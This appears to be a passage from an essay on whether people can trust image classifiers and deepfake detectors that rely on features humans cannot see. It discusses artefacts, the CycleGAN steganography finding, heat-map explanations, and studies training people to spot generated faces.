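The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt. People often trust things whose reasons they can't check. Most owners of a smoke alarm don't know how it detects smoke, and they rely on it because such alarms have worked in tests and in other homes. People could also come to trust a classifier because of its record.

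However, a classifier with a good record can fail when conditions change. One detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they saved the generated test pictures in the same format as the real ones, its score fell to 0.7254, because it had mostly learned to recognise the file format. If the developers had known this, they could have predicted the failure. So people don't always need to check a classifier's reasons, but they need grounds to expect that the features it uses will still predict the label in new conditions.

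People don't have to perceive a feature to check it, because they can sometimes measure it instead. Doctors check a patient's blood sugar with a meter, although nobody can see sugar dissolved in blood. Wang and colleagues did something similar themselves when they plotted the strength of each frequency in 100 real and 100 generated faces. The curves separated clearly at high frequencies, a difference that people can see in the plot but not in the faces.

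Whether people can see the features depends on the viewing conditions. In the mammogram study, radiologists could probably see most of the detail that the networks used.

A visible feature can also be a bad reason for a classification. A network that recognises disease by a hospital's label on an X-ray uses something anyone can read. Nor do people always need to see a feature to check whether it is sound. But visible features are easier to dispute. A customer who has been denied a refund can dispute a claim about a misshapen handle by looking at the photograph, but he would need software and an expert to dispute a claim about the photograph's spectrum.

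### Knowledge or artefact?

A feature that people miss may be a real discovery. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives the example of birds with an extra type of colour receptor. These birds may see strong colour contrasts in feathers that look dull to people, and the contrasts may help explain how the birds choose mates. Buckner also speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using complex patterns that span the whole molecule and that people can't grasp. Rejecting such patterns because they are hard to understand could mean giving up better scientific predictions.

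A feature can help to predict something without being a property of it. Buckner calls such features artefacts and distinguishes them from both signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was, but the scene contained no streak of light. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees. The jagged pattern in his vision predicted the forest perfectly but was not part of it. Another example is the ripple that appears beside an edge when a picture is rebuilt from a limited number of waves. The ripple shows correctly where the edge is but makes the brightness there wrong.

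Many arguments about adversarial perturbations are only about whether networks have learned noise or real patterns. Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that non-robust features often predict the label, and Buckner accepts that noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of them. He denies that predicting the label makes them real properties of the objects, because an artefact would predict it too. He also equates non-robust features with features people can't understand, which is not how Ilyas and colleagues defined them.

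What counts as an artefact depends partly on a person's purpose. Buckner mentions a film director who wanted lens flares and had some added afterwards. Similarly, a faint checkerboard pattern left by an image generator is a fault to an engineer who wants realistic pictures but good evidence for someone trying to find out where a picture came from.

Buckner recommends telling artefacts from discoveries by finding out which design choices produce which features, and by checking whether very different methods find the same feature. Agreement between methods is limited evidence if they all learn from the same data. Ten different networks trained on X-rays from one hospital could all learn to use the hospital's label on the images, so the data have to vary as well as the networks.

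Another of Buckner's tests is to intervene and see what happens to the pattern. Migraine medicine would remove the pattern from his vision but change nothing in the forest. A similar test is easy for a detector of generated pictures, since researchers can save a photograph in another format and see whether the detector's answer changes. In medicine the test is often impossible, because researchers can't give a patient a disease to see whether a faint texture appears in the scan. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds up in many situations.

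### A map that contains a hidden photograph

If checking a system's reasons is too hard, one could check only its output. But an output can look right and still contain information that people miss. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, a system that converts pictures from one style to another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Training rewards both for realistic output and also penalises

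‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

which measures how much a picture changes after a conversion there and back.

This penalty requires information that an ordinary map doesn't contain. A map shows a building as a plain grey shape, so many different photographs fit the same map. Yet when the researchers converted a photograph into a map and back, the result was nearly identical to the original. It even had the right pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

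F had stored the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine pattern, and G had learned to rebuild the photograph from it. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 damaged the rebuilt photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Noise that varied more slowly from pixel to pixel did little damage, so most of the information was in the finest detail. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed this information.

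The researchers could edit the hidden information. They added a tree to a photograph in two different places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. They could also start with almost any map and compute a faint change that made G produce a photograph of their choice, much as an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation. The change they needed became smaller during training because G became more sensitive to such patterns.

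Chu and colleagues describe the hidden pattern as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test whether people could see it. Maps have large flat areas with no texture to mask the pattern, so people probably miss it because it is so faint and fine. When the researchers zoomed in, they found variation in areas that had looked solid.

Hiding the detail lowered the loss, and no part of the loss penalised it, so the networks learned to do it without being told to. The researchers suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that F would not need to hide it in the colours. Other researchers later used CycleGAN to hide information in pictures on purpose, in a scheme described in *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

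These maps were correct, so someone who checked only whether the streets were in the right place would have approved them. But anyone who published one would also have published most of the photograph.

### Making hidden detail visible

Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by increasing the contrast within each small area of the map. When they did the same to a real map, the extra pattern was missing. A display like this is a compromise between discarding imperceptible features and accepting them unchecked, because the network keeps the features that make it accurate and the display shows them in a form people can see.

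The right display depends on why people can't see the detail. If a pattern is too fine, enlarging it helps. For example, Guo and colleagues found small oval and diamond-shaped textures in the skin of faces from StyleGAN3, a newer version of the generator. The textures are hard to see at normal size but clear when magnified. If a pattern is too faint, extra contrast helps. If the evidence is spread over the whole picture, a plot of the picture's frequencies next to the usual range for photographs would be more informative than a heat map.

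These displays need to be compared with ordinary pictures, because extra contrast also makes sensor noise and JPEG blocks more visible. They can also be misread as agreeing. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) places a Grad-CAM map beside a picture of faint compression irregularities and says they confirm each other. But in its example, the map is brightest on the mouth and eyes, while the irregularities are around the jaw. An analyst would still have to find out whether the irregularities came from tampering or ordinary resaving.

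A display also has to show what the classifier used. A magnified skin texture may be a real sign of a generated face even though the classifier based its answer on something else. To check whether the classifier used the texture, one could remove it, leave the rest of the face as it was, and see whether the answer changes.

### Do explanations help people find such cues?

People can't use a cue they don't suspect, even if it is visible. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital label, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps picked out the label and the stripes fairly well in pictures that contained them, but did not reliably reveal the blur. The maps also often highlighted the label when the network didn't rely on it.

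The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 to 5. For faulty classifiers, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map, so the heat map made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Warning people about possible false cues didn't change the median for heat maps. The median was 2 only among people who got this warning and also saw a measure of how much the classifier's answer depended on named concepts. That measure requires someone to name the suspected cue in advance.

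People can usually see the background blur that Adebayo and colleagues call "non-visible". But it looks like ordinary photography, so they have no reason to mention it.

More recent studies often measure whether people like an explanation or agree with it. Poletti and colleagues asked 100 people to mark the parts of generated pictures that looked artificial, then compared the marks with heat maps from 16 methods. Agreement was lower for pictures of people, where participants mostly marked faces and hands. The researchers treat the closest match as the most understandable explanation, but a map can match people's expectations without showing what the detector used. They also say earlier work has already established that these methods are accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the failures that Adebayo and Kuturin found.

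*LayLens* (2025) surveyed 15 people, who preferred simplified explanations of altered pictures in about 65 per cent of cases but did not rate them as significantly more accurate. Of the participants, 80 per cent felt more confident about spotting fakes in future, though this does not mean they would be better at it.

Guo and colleagues did measure skill, in an experiment with 524 people. Each person judged faces before and after a short video and some practice questions with explained answers. One group learned about flaws common to five generators, and the other learned only about the generator they were tested on. These are the average accuracies for single pictures, half of them real:

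| Generator | General lesson: before | After | Specific lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

The specific lesson helped with every generator. The general lesson made people worse at judging pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, because they more often mistook real photographs for generated ones. Five months later, accuracy had not dropped significantly among the 342 people who returned.

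Every group had a lesson, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But people hardly improved on GPT-5 faces after the general lesson, which suggests that practice alone helped little with those faces. The lesson told people to zoom in and what to look for, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing the skin texture in StyleGAN3 faces from the benefit of knowing what it meant.

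The lessons described flaws researchers had found by inspecting pictures, not the features a detector had used. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of how well people detect fake videos, lists explanations from detectors as a subject for future research. A direct test would show one group only a detector's score, a second group the score with a heat map, and a third group the score with an enlarged or amplified view. It would then measure how often each group accepted the detector's mistakes.
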